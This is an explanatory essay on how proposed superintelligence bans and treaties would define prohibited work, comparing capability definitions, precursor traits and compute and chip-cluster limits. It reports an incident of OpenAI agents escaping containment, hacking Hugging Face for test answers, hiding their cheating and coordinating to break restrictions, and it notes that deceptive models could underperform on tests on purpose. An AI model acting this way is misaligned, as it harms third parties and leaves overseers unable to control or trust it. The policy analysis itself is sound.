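# Where permitted AI research ends and prohibited superintelligence development begins

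## What a prohibition would have to define

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several AI companies have said they intend to build it. Since October 2025, researchers, campaigners and legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed prohibiting its development, some permanently and others until scientists agree it can be done safely.

A prohibition on superintelligence development needs a rule that separates permitted work from prohibited work. Nobody can yet describe a superintelligence the way a treaty can describe a nuclear weapon, and much of the work that might lead to one also produces better translation software and medical tools. So drafters have to prohibit some earlier act, and they disagree about which: training a system with certain abilities, using more than a certain amount of computation, studying certain methods, letting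 AI improve AI, or only releasing and using the result.

### The calls for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, released its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The statement's signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and until the public firmly supports it. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, along with Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. By June 2026 the institute counted 134,015 signatures.

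It is less clear which acts the signatories want to forbid, because the sentence they signed can be read either as a ban or as a demand for adequate safety measures. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, who signed, as saying that experts "want to ban it". It also quotes Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher and fellow signatory, as calling the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for such measures.

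*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is much more specific. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published it in November 2025. It drafts a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and some research into AI methods.

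In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short slot to argue for a new law. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to ask for his support. They did not get it, although *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was "exploring" narrower measures on national security. A minister said in a written answer that the government's general policy is to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

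The second reading of Sobel's bill, its first full debate, was due on 13 November, but the bill is not among the 22 private members' bills that UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists for that day. Its prospects were poor anyway. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, bills from individual MPs very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support. The subject has nevertheless stayed on the agenda. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported that the Commons had scheduled its first chamber debate on regulating advanced AI for 19 November. According to Byrne's (2026) transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham gave a committee of MPs four principles for AI on 30 November, none of them a prohibition: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers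 and a focus on public benefit.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until guidelines are in place, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### How an advanced system is made

Today's advanced AI systems are built around models. A model is a set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it behaves. A leading model has hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters. Developers produce these numbers through training runs, which are computations that set or change the parameters, rather than writing them by hand. Suppose a company wants a model that can run long scientific projects.

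AI research starts with an idea, such as a different way to arrange the model's internal parts, a cleaner mix of training text, or a new way of scoring answers. Ideas like these add up to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods or data that reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues treat it as one of the two things that drive AI forward, along with large numbers of specialised chips. An outsider can observe an idea only if the researcher publishes it or talks about it.

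The team then runs small experiments. It trains one small model with the change and one without, compares them, and repeats the comparison at slightly larger sizes to judge whether the gain will last at full scale. This takes fairly little equipment. Sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* likens a cluster of that size to the one at a well-funded university lab. A visitor to the server room couldn't tell from the running chips whether the team was testing a step towards superintelligence or a better spelling corrector. The visitor would have to read the code, and might not be sure even then. This is dual-use research, which has legitimate purposes but whose results could also cause serious harm.

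If the experiments look good, the company moves to pre-training, the first large training run, which creates a general model. Developers usually have the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and adjust its parameters slightly after each error. They measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or a 4 followed by 24 zeros. A compute threshold is a legal limit or trigger set as an amount of training computation.

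Pre-training is the easiest step to see from outside before release. A leading developer needs thousands of expensive chips, which come from very few suppliers, and a great deal of electricity. Scher and colleagues would look for training sites through means such as supply-chain records, power use, inspections and whistleblowers. Outsiders can't see how capable the model will turn out to be, and the developers don't fully know either. They can forecast fairly well how accurately a bigger model will predict text, but much less well which skills it will have.

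Post-training covers all training after pre-training. It turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions, and it can add considerable skill at programming or mathematics. One form is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model on further data or tasks, usually with far less computation than pre-training. Another is distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's ability. Post-training can run on the same chips that serve customers, so outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from ordinary business.

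After training, the company builds scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets the system do more without further training. Scaffolding may give the model a memory, a web browser and a loop that keeps it working until the job is finished, or it may connect several models that divide a task among themselves. Developers call the result an agent. Running a trained model, with or without scaffolding, is called inference. Inference leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so a rule about training runs does not cover it. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) describes how operators now set an agent a task and leave it to work for hours or days with little or no further instruction. An observer who saw the building's power bill could tell that the chips were busy, but not what they were doing.

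During internal use, a company's staff work with a model that the public does not have. They may use it to write code, run experiments or help design its successor. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to Burnham that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models" and that there is evidence this speeds up development. Burnham read from the letter at a hearing on 30 November. The most extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. Outsiders depend on what the company chooses to disclose about internal use. At the same hearing, Liam Byrne, an MP, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

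AI systems can also cause harm before customers use them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* recounts an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, another AI firm, looking for the answers to their assignment.

Release comes last and gives outsiders their first chance to test the model. The company may offer the model as a service, in which case it can still monitor use and switch the model off. Or it may publish an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and which the company can't take back.

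Laboratories don't keep to this order in practice. One model is in internal use while the next is in pre-training, and post-training may restart after release. But the differences in how visible the stages are remain fairly stable, which is awkward for legislators. Outsiders can see a large training run and a release, but mostly can't see the ideas that precede the training run or the internal use that precedes the release.

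### What the word leaves open

A law prohibiting superintelligence would have to define it, and existing proposals do so differently. The Future of Life Institute defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. MIRI's draft requires it to be substantially smarter than humans at all of them. ControlAI's draft for the UK, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Its test does not mention intelligence. A model that outperformed all humans at most cognitive tasks but did badly at a few would meet the institute's definition but not MIRI's. Only the UK bill might cover a model that was poor at science but extraordinarily good at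 breaking into military networks.

Even if everyone agreed on a definition, the larger difficulty of timing would remain. People fear the finished system, and if the fear is right, enforcement stops working once that system exists. This is especially plain in the British definition, under which the clearest proof that someone had broken the law would be that the police could no longer do anything about it. Testers might infer the danger earlier from a weaker model's results, but then the law would really be restricting the weaker model. Scher and colleagues accept this openly. They want to halt progress well short of superintelligence, before anyone builds human-level systems that could automate AI research.

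ControlAI's draft would also regulate three kinds of precursor to superintelligence. It treats computing capacity as a "precursor resource", and designated suppliers would have to keep a register of who gets it and how much. It lists four "precursor skills": carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology such as weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction. (More generally, a capability that a law treats as a sign that a system is close to superintelligence is called a precursor trait.) Finally, it names automated AI research and development as a "precursor accelerant", which nobody would be allowed to pursue intentionally. Of the steps above, the resource rules would mostly affect large training runs, the skill rules would mostly affect training data and post-training, and the accelerant rule would mostly affect internal use.

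A person would commit an offence by intentionally working to develop a superintelligent system or to facilitate its development, or by recklessly disregarding the risk of doing so. "Facilitate" includes work designed to materially improve a precursor skill. Individuals could face life in prison, and companies could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. It would be no defence to a charge of intentional development that the work was meant to do good or was an adjunct to other research.

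### Five tests for a boundary

Whatever act a law picks out, the same five questions apply to it.

1. Does the boundary track the danger? A rule does this well if crossing the line really does bring a dangerous system closer, and staying behind it doesn't.
2. Can anyone check it before the harm? An inspector needs something to look at while there is still time to stop the work. Chips and electricity qualify. A researcher's intentions mostly don't.
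3. Does it tell people in advance what is forbidden? This matters a great deal when the penalty is prison. Under ControlAI's draft an improvement in a skill is "material" if an expert evaluator would consider it a meaningful increase, and a developer may find that out only after the training run is over. Regulations could set thresholds, but the draft treats those as evidence and not as conclusive.
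4. Does it survive redesign of the work? Developers can split one job into several, replace training with scaffolding or move a step to another country. Some will do so to get round the law, and others simply because it is cheaper.
5. What harmless work does it stop? The cost includes research that people drop because they can't tell which side of the line it is on.

A ban's definition should match the danger and be possible to check in time, but these requirements conflict. The British definition of the finished system matches the danger about as closely as words can, but it is very hard to check in time. A limit on the size of training runs is easier to check because an inspector can estimate a run's size before it ends, but size is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do.

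Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it prohibits harmless conduct. For example, hospitals might ask a security firm to train a model to break into their networks so that they can repair the weak points. A criminal would want the same skill. On a plain reading of ControlAI's draft, the firm would be working to improve a precursor skill, and its good purpose would not be a legal defense.

An under-inclusive rule misses conduct that is just as dangerous as what it forbids. If a law bans training runs above a certain size but doesn't restrict training methods, a developer who waits two years for better algorithms may be able to stay under the limit and still build the model the law was meant to prevent.

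## Banning systems by what they can do

### The case for naming the danger

A prohibition can forbid any system with certain capabilities, however its developer built it. Such a rule targets what people fear, a system that could take control away from them. Limits on training runs or research protect people only while the restricted activity remains the way to build such a system, and AI methods change quickly.

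ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* puts this argument to Americans who want to stop new data centres from being built. The group argues that a construction ban would constrain one part of the supply chain, but companies could still improve their algorithms, build abroad or find another way. ControlAI would rather ban superintelligence itself and treat its precursors separately.

Three companies could each build a system that can break into power grids without human help, the first with an enormous training run, the second by distilling a rival's model, and the third by connecting several ordinary models with scaffolding. A limit on the size of training runs might cover only the first system, while a ban on systems with that capability would cover all three. The ban would not cover a fourth company's weather-forecasting system, even if it used as much computation as the first.

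AI companies have accepted similar limits, at least on paper. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites statements by Meta that it would "stop development" and by OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their systems outgrew the companies' ability to operate them safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors say their bill would hold the companies to these commitments. But a criminal statute has to be much more exact than a company's promise, because each company decides for itself when its own promise applies.

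### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid

The Sanders and Casar bill, S. 5493, faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Even if it fails, later proposals may reuse its wording. When an interviewer asked Casar in November how a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement would work, he pointed to this bill.

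The bill forbids any system that meets either of two definitions of artificial superintelligence, according to the text reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The first covers any system whose cognitive performance exceeds that of humans in most domains or tasks. The second covers any system that could plan to destroy or disempower humanity and succeed.

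Three weeks earlier, the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had put out a slightly different definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that predates the bill. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. A system that only equalled people across a broad range of tasks would be a prohibited superintelligence under the summary's wording, but would fall outside the first part of the definition that Stan reports, which requires a system to exceed human performance.

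The summary's definition also covered a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden capabilities. Press accounts of the introduced bill give the definition without this phrase. Without similar wording, a developer could train a system, suppress its most dangerous abilities just before an inspection, and restore them afterwards with a little fine-tuning.

The word "easily" is hard to apply because how easy a modification is depends on who attempts it and when. A leading laboratory might need only an afternoon to make a modification that is beyond a hobbyist. A modification that is beyond everyone in March might also be simple by June because somebody has published a new technique, and the model's legal status would then change even though the model itself had not.

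Most of the bill's practical force probably comes from a further set of provisions on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". This is the bill's term for precursor traits. It lists six, of which the libertarian magazine Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe five:

- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
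- the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, meaning to give real help to someone trying to make one
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity to modify its own functions

The sponsors' announcement also named subverting shutdown commands as a dangerous ability that the ban would cover, and this may be the sixth.

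According to Reason, the bill says that no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy, internally or externally, a system that shows even one of these traits. The ban therefore covers investors as well as the engineers who train such a system, and presumably anyone who has downloaded one as an open-weight model. A rule that covered only product releases would miss internal deployment.

The criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations, so prosecutors would not have to show that anyone meant to build a forbidden system. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A laboratory director who went ahead with a model after reading an internal warning that it might be able to run AI research by itself could be prosecuted even if she hoped the warning was wrong.

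Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, which Sanders and Casar compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their summary also includes a "corporate death penalty" for companies, a phrase that usually means dissolving a company by revoking its charter. Under the summary, both punishments would apply to anyone who violates or circumvents the rules, or attempts to.

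The bill's separate pause on advanced AI development uses a different boundary, based on training computation. According to Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, a system counts as advanced if its developer trained it with 10²⁵ or more operations, about two and a half times what DeepSeek-R1 took. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Full staffing depends on appropriations and confirmations, so a hostile Congress could prolong the pause by not acting on them.

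Stan reports that after the pause, companies would need a charter from the department before building or selling advanced AI. According to Roll Call, developers would submit plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

It isn't obvious how the charters fit with the ban on precursor traits. A chartered company would presumably want its next model to be better at programming, which is a large part of automating AI research. In the early summary, the new department would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that a developer could repair a system that had them. But a developer can only remove a capability from a system that already has it, and the bill forbids building or possessing such a system. Accounts of the bill also differ in tone on this point, which would matter a great deal to a developer. Stan describes self-modification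 as a warning sign to watch for, while Roll Call reports that Casar drew attention to a ban on systems with such traits.

### Other legal definitions

A year earlier, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a definition for a milder purpose, evaluating advanced AI. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, would require the Secretary of Energy to set up a programme to do this. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the programme would have to examine systems that can work unaided for long stretches, do at least as well as people in most domains, and "potentially" rewrite themselves to escape human control. Developers who broke the bill's rules would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

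If a system must have all of these features, the definition in S. 2938 is narrower than the one in S. 5493. A model that answered every scientific question better than any scientist, but lost track of its task after twenty minutes of independent work, would meet the first part of the Sanders and Casar definition but not this one. But S. 2938 also includes systems that only match human cognition, and the word "potentially" lowers its standard of proof for self-modification.

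MIRI's draft treaty supplements its broad description of superintelligence with an operational definition, which covers any AI so far above human cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The second part of the Sanders and Casar definition is nearly the same but adds disempowerment. This addition is sensible because a system that took permanent control of every government but left everyone alive would not meet MIRI's operational definition.

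| Proposal | What counts as superintelligence | What the definition decides |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5493, early summary | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could disempower humanity | Which systems nobody may develop or deploy |
| S. 5493, as introduced | Beats humans in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | The same, alongside a separate ban on precursor traits |
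| S. 2938 | Works autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds humans in most domains, and might modify itself to escape control | Which systems federal evaluators must examine |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Could plan and carry out humanity's destruction | What the treaty aims to prevent, mainly through limits on training and research |
| ControlAI's UK draft | Could seriously damage national security by overcoming the state's defences | Whether a developer has committed a crime |

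The last column matters at least as much as the middle one. A loose definition does little harm in S. 2938, where a mistake usually means that officials test a system they could have ignored. It also does little harm in MIRI's draft, because a company would reach a limit on training long before anybody had to decide whether its system could end the human race. Under S. 5493 and the British draft, people could go to prison over the same kind of uncertainty.

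### Trying the words on real systems

The first part of the S. 5493 definition requires a count of domains or tasks, but no agreed list exists. If a tester draws up 100 tasks and a model beats people at 55 of them, the model is a superintelligence. If a second tester, acting just as honestly, adds 20 tasks that involve reading diagrams or judging physical objects, and the model fails them all, its share falls to 46% and it is legal again.

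The comparison also depends on which humans the testers choose. The Future of Life Institute's definition requires a system to outperform all humans, while press accounts of S. 5493 refer only to human performance. A model might easily beat a typical adult at tax law, organic chemistry and Portuguese but still do worse than a tax lawyer, a chemist and a Portuguese teacher in their own subjects. The leading models may already exceed a standard based on the typical adult, but one based on the best specialist in each field would be harder to reach.

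The second part of the definition is much closer to what people fear, but no one can test for it. Evaluators can check whether a system can find weaknesses in a copy of a hospital network or give useful answers about dangerous viruses. They then have to judge whether these abilities would be enough for a plan against humanity to succeed despite human resistance. A cautious expert and an optimistic one could reach opposite conclusions from the same results.

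Testers can examine the precursor traits in systems that don't yet threaten everyone, which makes the ban enforceable in time but also extends it to existing products. Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies are developing today, and he relies mostly on the sponsors' words. Their September press release said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursor traits, and the ban would cover a system that has either one.

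Schlangen also objects to the general definition of a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. If the six traits are only examples, this phrase might cover almost any useful improvement, such as better memory or stronger mathematics. If the list is complete, the phrase does little to broaden the definition. A court would probably have to decide which reading is right in a case against a developer.

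The word "greatly" in the first trait is also vague. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that the use of AI in research explained most of the acceleration. Reason concedes that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but notes that "automate" has no such qualifier. Programmers have for years automated parts of AI research with ordinary scripts that start experiments overnight and tabulate the results. The sponsors surely don't mean to cover those scripts, but the bill's wording, as quoted, doesn't specify how much of the process a system must automate.

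A ban on deception is even harder to limit to dangerous cases. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions, according to Axios. Most people would want a law to cover that. But a model that plays poker has to bluff, and a model that helps train bank staff may need to write convincing fraudulent emails. A ban on self-modification could also cover harmless behavior. Many agents keep notes that change how they behave the next day, or install a tool when a job requires one. The phrase "modify its own functions" describes these agents as well as one that rewrites its own safety controls, which is far more serious.

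One weakness in Schlangen's argument is that a press release is not a legal finding, and politicians who want to alarm the public have reason to describe today's models in the strongest terms. A prosecutor would need evidence about a particular system. Supporters can also accept his reading and say that if current models already deceive their operators and break into other companies' computers, the law ought to cover them. Sanders said he wanted to "immediately pause the development of increasingly powerful AI", and Casar said that Congress should ban systems "too powerful to control".

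That reply defends a ban on some current systems without identifying them. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. A company designing a drug discovery model would need to know early in development whether the model's chemistry capabilities counted as weapons uplift.

### Leaving the hard cases to experts

Supporters of banning systems by capability can answer that laws often use categories with uncertain edges and let qualified people decide the hard cases. ControlAI's British draft, for example, leaves expert evaluators to judge whether an improvement is material. Sanders and Casar propose an advisory board of AI experts to give the new department "independent scientific and technical advice". Casar has also defended outside judgement more generally, saying that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own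 tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

American medicines law depends on whether qualified experts consider a drug safe and effective, and occasional disagreement among them doesn't make the law unworkable. But a drug company asks the regulator first. It can submit its trial results and try again if refused, and it commits an offence by selling without approval, not by misjudging what experts would think. The charter system in S. 5493 works roughly this way. The ban on precursor traits, as Reason describes it, does not, because a person breaks it by developing or possessing a system with those traits.

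Criminal law sometimes attaches prison sentences to disputed technical categories. Since 1986, the United States has treated a chemical intended for human consumption as an illegal drug if it is "substantially similar" to one in structure and effect, and chemists regularly disagree in court about what is similar enough. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors using this law must prove the defendant knew the substance was controlled or knew the features that made it count as controlled. The Court said this requirement reduces the concern that the law is too vague.

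The categories in S. 5493 are at least as contestable, and its mental standard is lower, since recklessness is enough. A drafter who wanted to keep the capability line could require knowledge for the criminal offence and leave reckless cases to fines or the loss of a charter. The drafter could also let developers ask the department for a binding ruling before they train. Either change would give people fairer warning, but the second would still require officials to predict what an untrained model will be able to do.

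### Measuring too late

A developer can work out the size of a training run in advance, but has to train the model to find out what it can do. By the time a test shows that a model can automate AI research, the company already has the prohibited model on its servers, where staff could misuse it or thieves could copy it.

Developers can narrow the gap by saving copies of the model during training and testing each one. This helps if abilities grow gradually, but less if a skill improves sharply between two tests. It doesn't detect abilities that appear when engineers add scaffolding after training.

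The results also depend on how hard the testers try. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and Google added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and one language model's score rose from 18% to 79% with no change to its parameters. An evaluator who had tested the model without those words would have reported that it was bad at arithmetic. Tools, more attempts at each question and longer working time can have similar effects. A test score therefore shows the least that a system can do, and a system that fails a test may still have the forbidden ability.

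Large groups of agents make this worse. The OpenAI agents sent one another tens of thousands of messages as they worked out how to break their restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to discover it, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Testing a single copy of the model might have revealed little about what a thousand copies would do together. A system that can deceive humans, the fourth trait on the list above, could in principle do badly on a test on purpose.

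Making possession a crime also discourages developers from testing their models thoroughly, because the results may be used to convict them, and a company that tests lightly can claim ignorance. The recklessness standard partly offsets this, since a developer who deliberately avoids finding out what its model can do may be ignoring an obvious risk. It would be better for someone else to do the testing. Under the early summary, the new department would monitor leading systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", which would put officials inside the companies during training and internal use. But they could still only measure what a system can do with the methods known at the time.

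Drafters can compensate by setting the forbidden level well below the dangerous one. If better prompting and tools might double what a system can do, the legal limit has to be about half the danger level, and the law will prohibit many harmless systems. Nobody knows how large this margin should be, because it depends on techniques not yet invented. The ban fails its purpose if the margin is too small and becomes a general halt on advanced AI if it is very large. Sanders and Casar avoided the question in their temporary pause by defining the threshold as a number of training operations.

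## Limiting the size of training runs

### A number that developers know in advance

A developer can calculate the size of a training run before it starts. For most language models, the total number of operations is about six times the number of parameters the model uses at each step, multiplied by the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. The six covers about two operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it.

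DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses 37 billion parameters at each step. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues report. If the law had set a limit of 10²⁴, DeepSeek's engineers would have known months in advance that their planned run was more than three times the limit. They could have complied by cutting the training data to 4.5 trillion tokens. A laboratory director cannot do a similar calculation to find out whether her next model might be able to automate AI research.

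Two experts may disagree about whether a model "greatly" accelerates research, but they should get similar counts of the operations used to train it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges some technical ambiguity about what to count, which a detailed standard could probably settle. Treaties have used numerical limits for this reason before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which left less room to argue about which tests were too large.

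Governments can also enforce a limit on computation by watching the supply of chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds, and just three firms produce the fast memory that goes with them. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that the hardware is scarce, expensive and very hard to produce, whereas software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily.

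### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. A more recent draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the lowest cap of the four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Its Article II counts fine-tuning as a training run, and its Article IV applies different rules to runs of different sizes. The last column of the table below shows how long a run of each size would take on sixteen H100 chips, the largest group that an owner could keep outside the treaty's monitored sites.

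| Size of run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than 73 days |

A government would have to report a run in the middle band to the treaty's technical body before training started. The report would include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. They would also check that the developer was using only methods on an approved list.

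During training, the technical body could ask for saved copies of the model and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities. The draft therefore relies partly on capability tests, but on models small enough that discovering a worrying capability late should be survivable. Scher and colleagues say that models at the bottom of this band have so far seemed harmless.

The approval rule would apply to far more than the leading companies. MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ run costs about a million dollars, so a run of 10²² should cost very roughly $10,000. A university group in Ohio wanting to spend slightly more would need written permission from both a Chinese and an American inspector, and would have to give the technical body's staff supervised access to its data. The inspectors could not take away data or storage devices, but some researchers would probably still choose a smaller project to avoid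 these requirements.

The technical body could authorise exceptions, called carve-outs, for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A developer with a carve-out might be allowed to train above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or might have its training runs in the middle band approved by default. The body's director-general would decide which activities were safe enough, and the United States and China could each veto the decision. Weather forecasting is not among the listed examples, so the developer of a very large forecasting model would have to argue for a carve-out.

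The limit on post-training is ten times lower because it is mainly meant for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight, and no treaty could realistically stop people from running their copies, but it might stop them from training those models much further. The draft therefore treats any training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, so people could keep using old models and fine-tune them with up to 10²³ FLOP. How much a developer could gain from modifications below that limit is a separate problem.

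### Sixteen chips

The times in the table follow from the speed of the chips. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. In FP8, which uses eight bits, it can do about twice as many, or 1.98 × 10¹⁵. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume that a training run uses half of this capacity:

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

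At that rate, sixteen chips need about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to do 10²² operations. A run of 10²⁴ operations is a hundred times larger and takes 730 days. A developer could not reduce the count by switching to the less precise eight-bit format, because the draft counts each eight-bit operation as a full operation.

Article V applies to any connected group of AI chips with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s. The draft measures capacity in H100-equivalents, so a smaller number of faster chips reaches the same limit. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed it. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, governments would have to find all such clusters, register them and bring them into declared sites that inspectors could visit. A large data centre could stay where it was and remain privately owned, but the owner of a smaller cluster might have to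 move the chips into a larger facility and use them remotely.

The cluster limit and the training limit depend on each other. If a treaty had only the training limit, a company with 1,000 H100s in an unregistered warehouse could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than twelve days, probably before anyone found the warehouse. With only the cluster limit, a company could register 100,000 chips and pass 10²⁴ FLOP every three hours without breaking any rule. When both limits apply, inspectors can supervise the sites where a banned run would be quick, and anyone who stays under the cluster limit would need two years. MIRI calls a run of that length unprecedented and thinks somebody might detect it.

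The cluster limit is less effective at enforcing the compute limit on post-training. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model could pass 10²³ FLOP in 73 days on sixteen chips, at a site not due for inspection. Scher and colleagues say the cluster limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents. That would double every time in the table, but governments would also have to find even smaller groups of chips, and MIRI already doubts that anyone could reliably monitor clusters of sixteen.

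An owner could also try to avoid the limit by linking several small clusters. The draft counts chips as a single cluster if they share a site, are in machines connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on the same job. It also forbids owners from splitting up a cluster or rotating chips between sites to avoid the limit. These rules cover linked clusters, but inspectors would still have to discover that chips at different sites were being used together.

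### Presuming the purpose

ControlAI's British draft requires prosecutors to prove intention or recklessness. A company that had secretly carried out a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could reply, perhaps truthfully, that it was making translation software. Scher and colleagues avoid this dispute over the developer's aim with a clause in Article II. Under that clause, AI development that violates the limits in Article IV without the technical body's explicit authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

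The clause lets inspectors check records for how large a run was and whether anyone had approved it, instead of having to judge the developer's intent. It also suits Scher and colleagues' aim of stopping people from creating a superintelligence by accident, since a developer's innocent purpose would not prevent that.

The wording may be too broad for small training runs. A small company that used sixteen chips for eight days without approval would break the approval rule in Article IV, even though its run was far below the banned size. If the "limits" in the clause include the approval rule, the treaty would presume that this company was trying to build a superintelligence. Drafters could easily restrict the presumption to runs covered by the two bans.

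Between governments, the presumption would prevent a state from excusing a hidden training run by claiming it was for medical research. It would work less well in the trial of an individual. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a judge could not relieve prosecutors of proving intent by telling jurors that the law presumes it. Congress could avoid this problem by making it a crime to knowingly exceed the training limit, whatever the purpose. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the defendant knew the size of the run, which is much easier than proving a plan to build a superintelligence.

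### Caps a thousand times higher

Koopmanschap and Barten found that the four proposals set total bans at very different levels. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, while Aguirre and, separately, Miotti and colleagues (2025) would set the limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times the MIRI figure. On the assumptions above, a company with 100,000 H100s would take nearly four months to reach 10²⁷.

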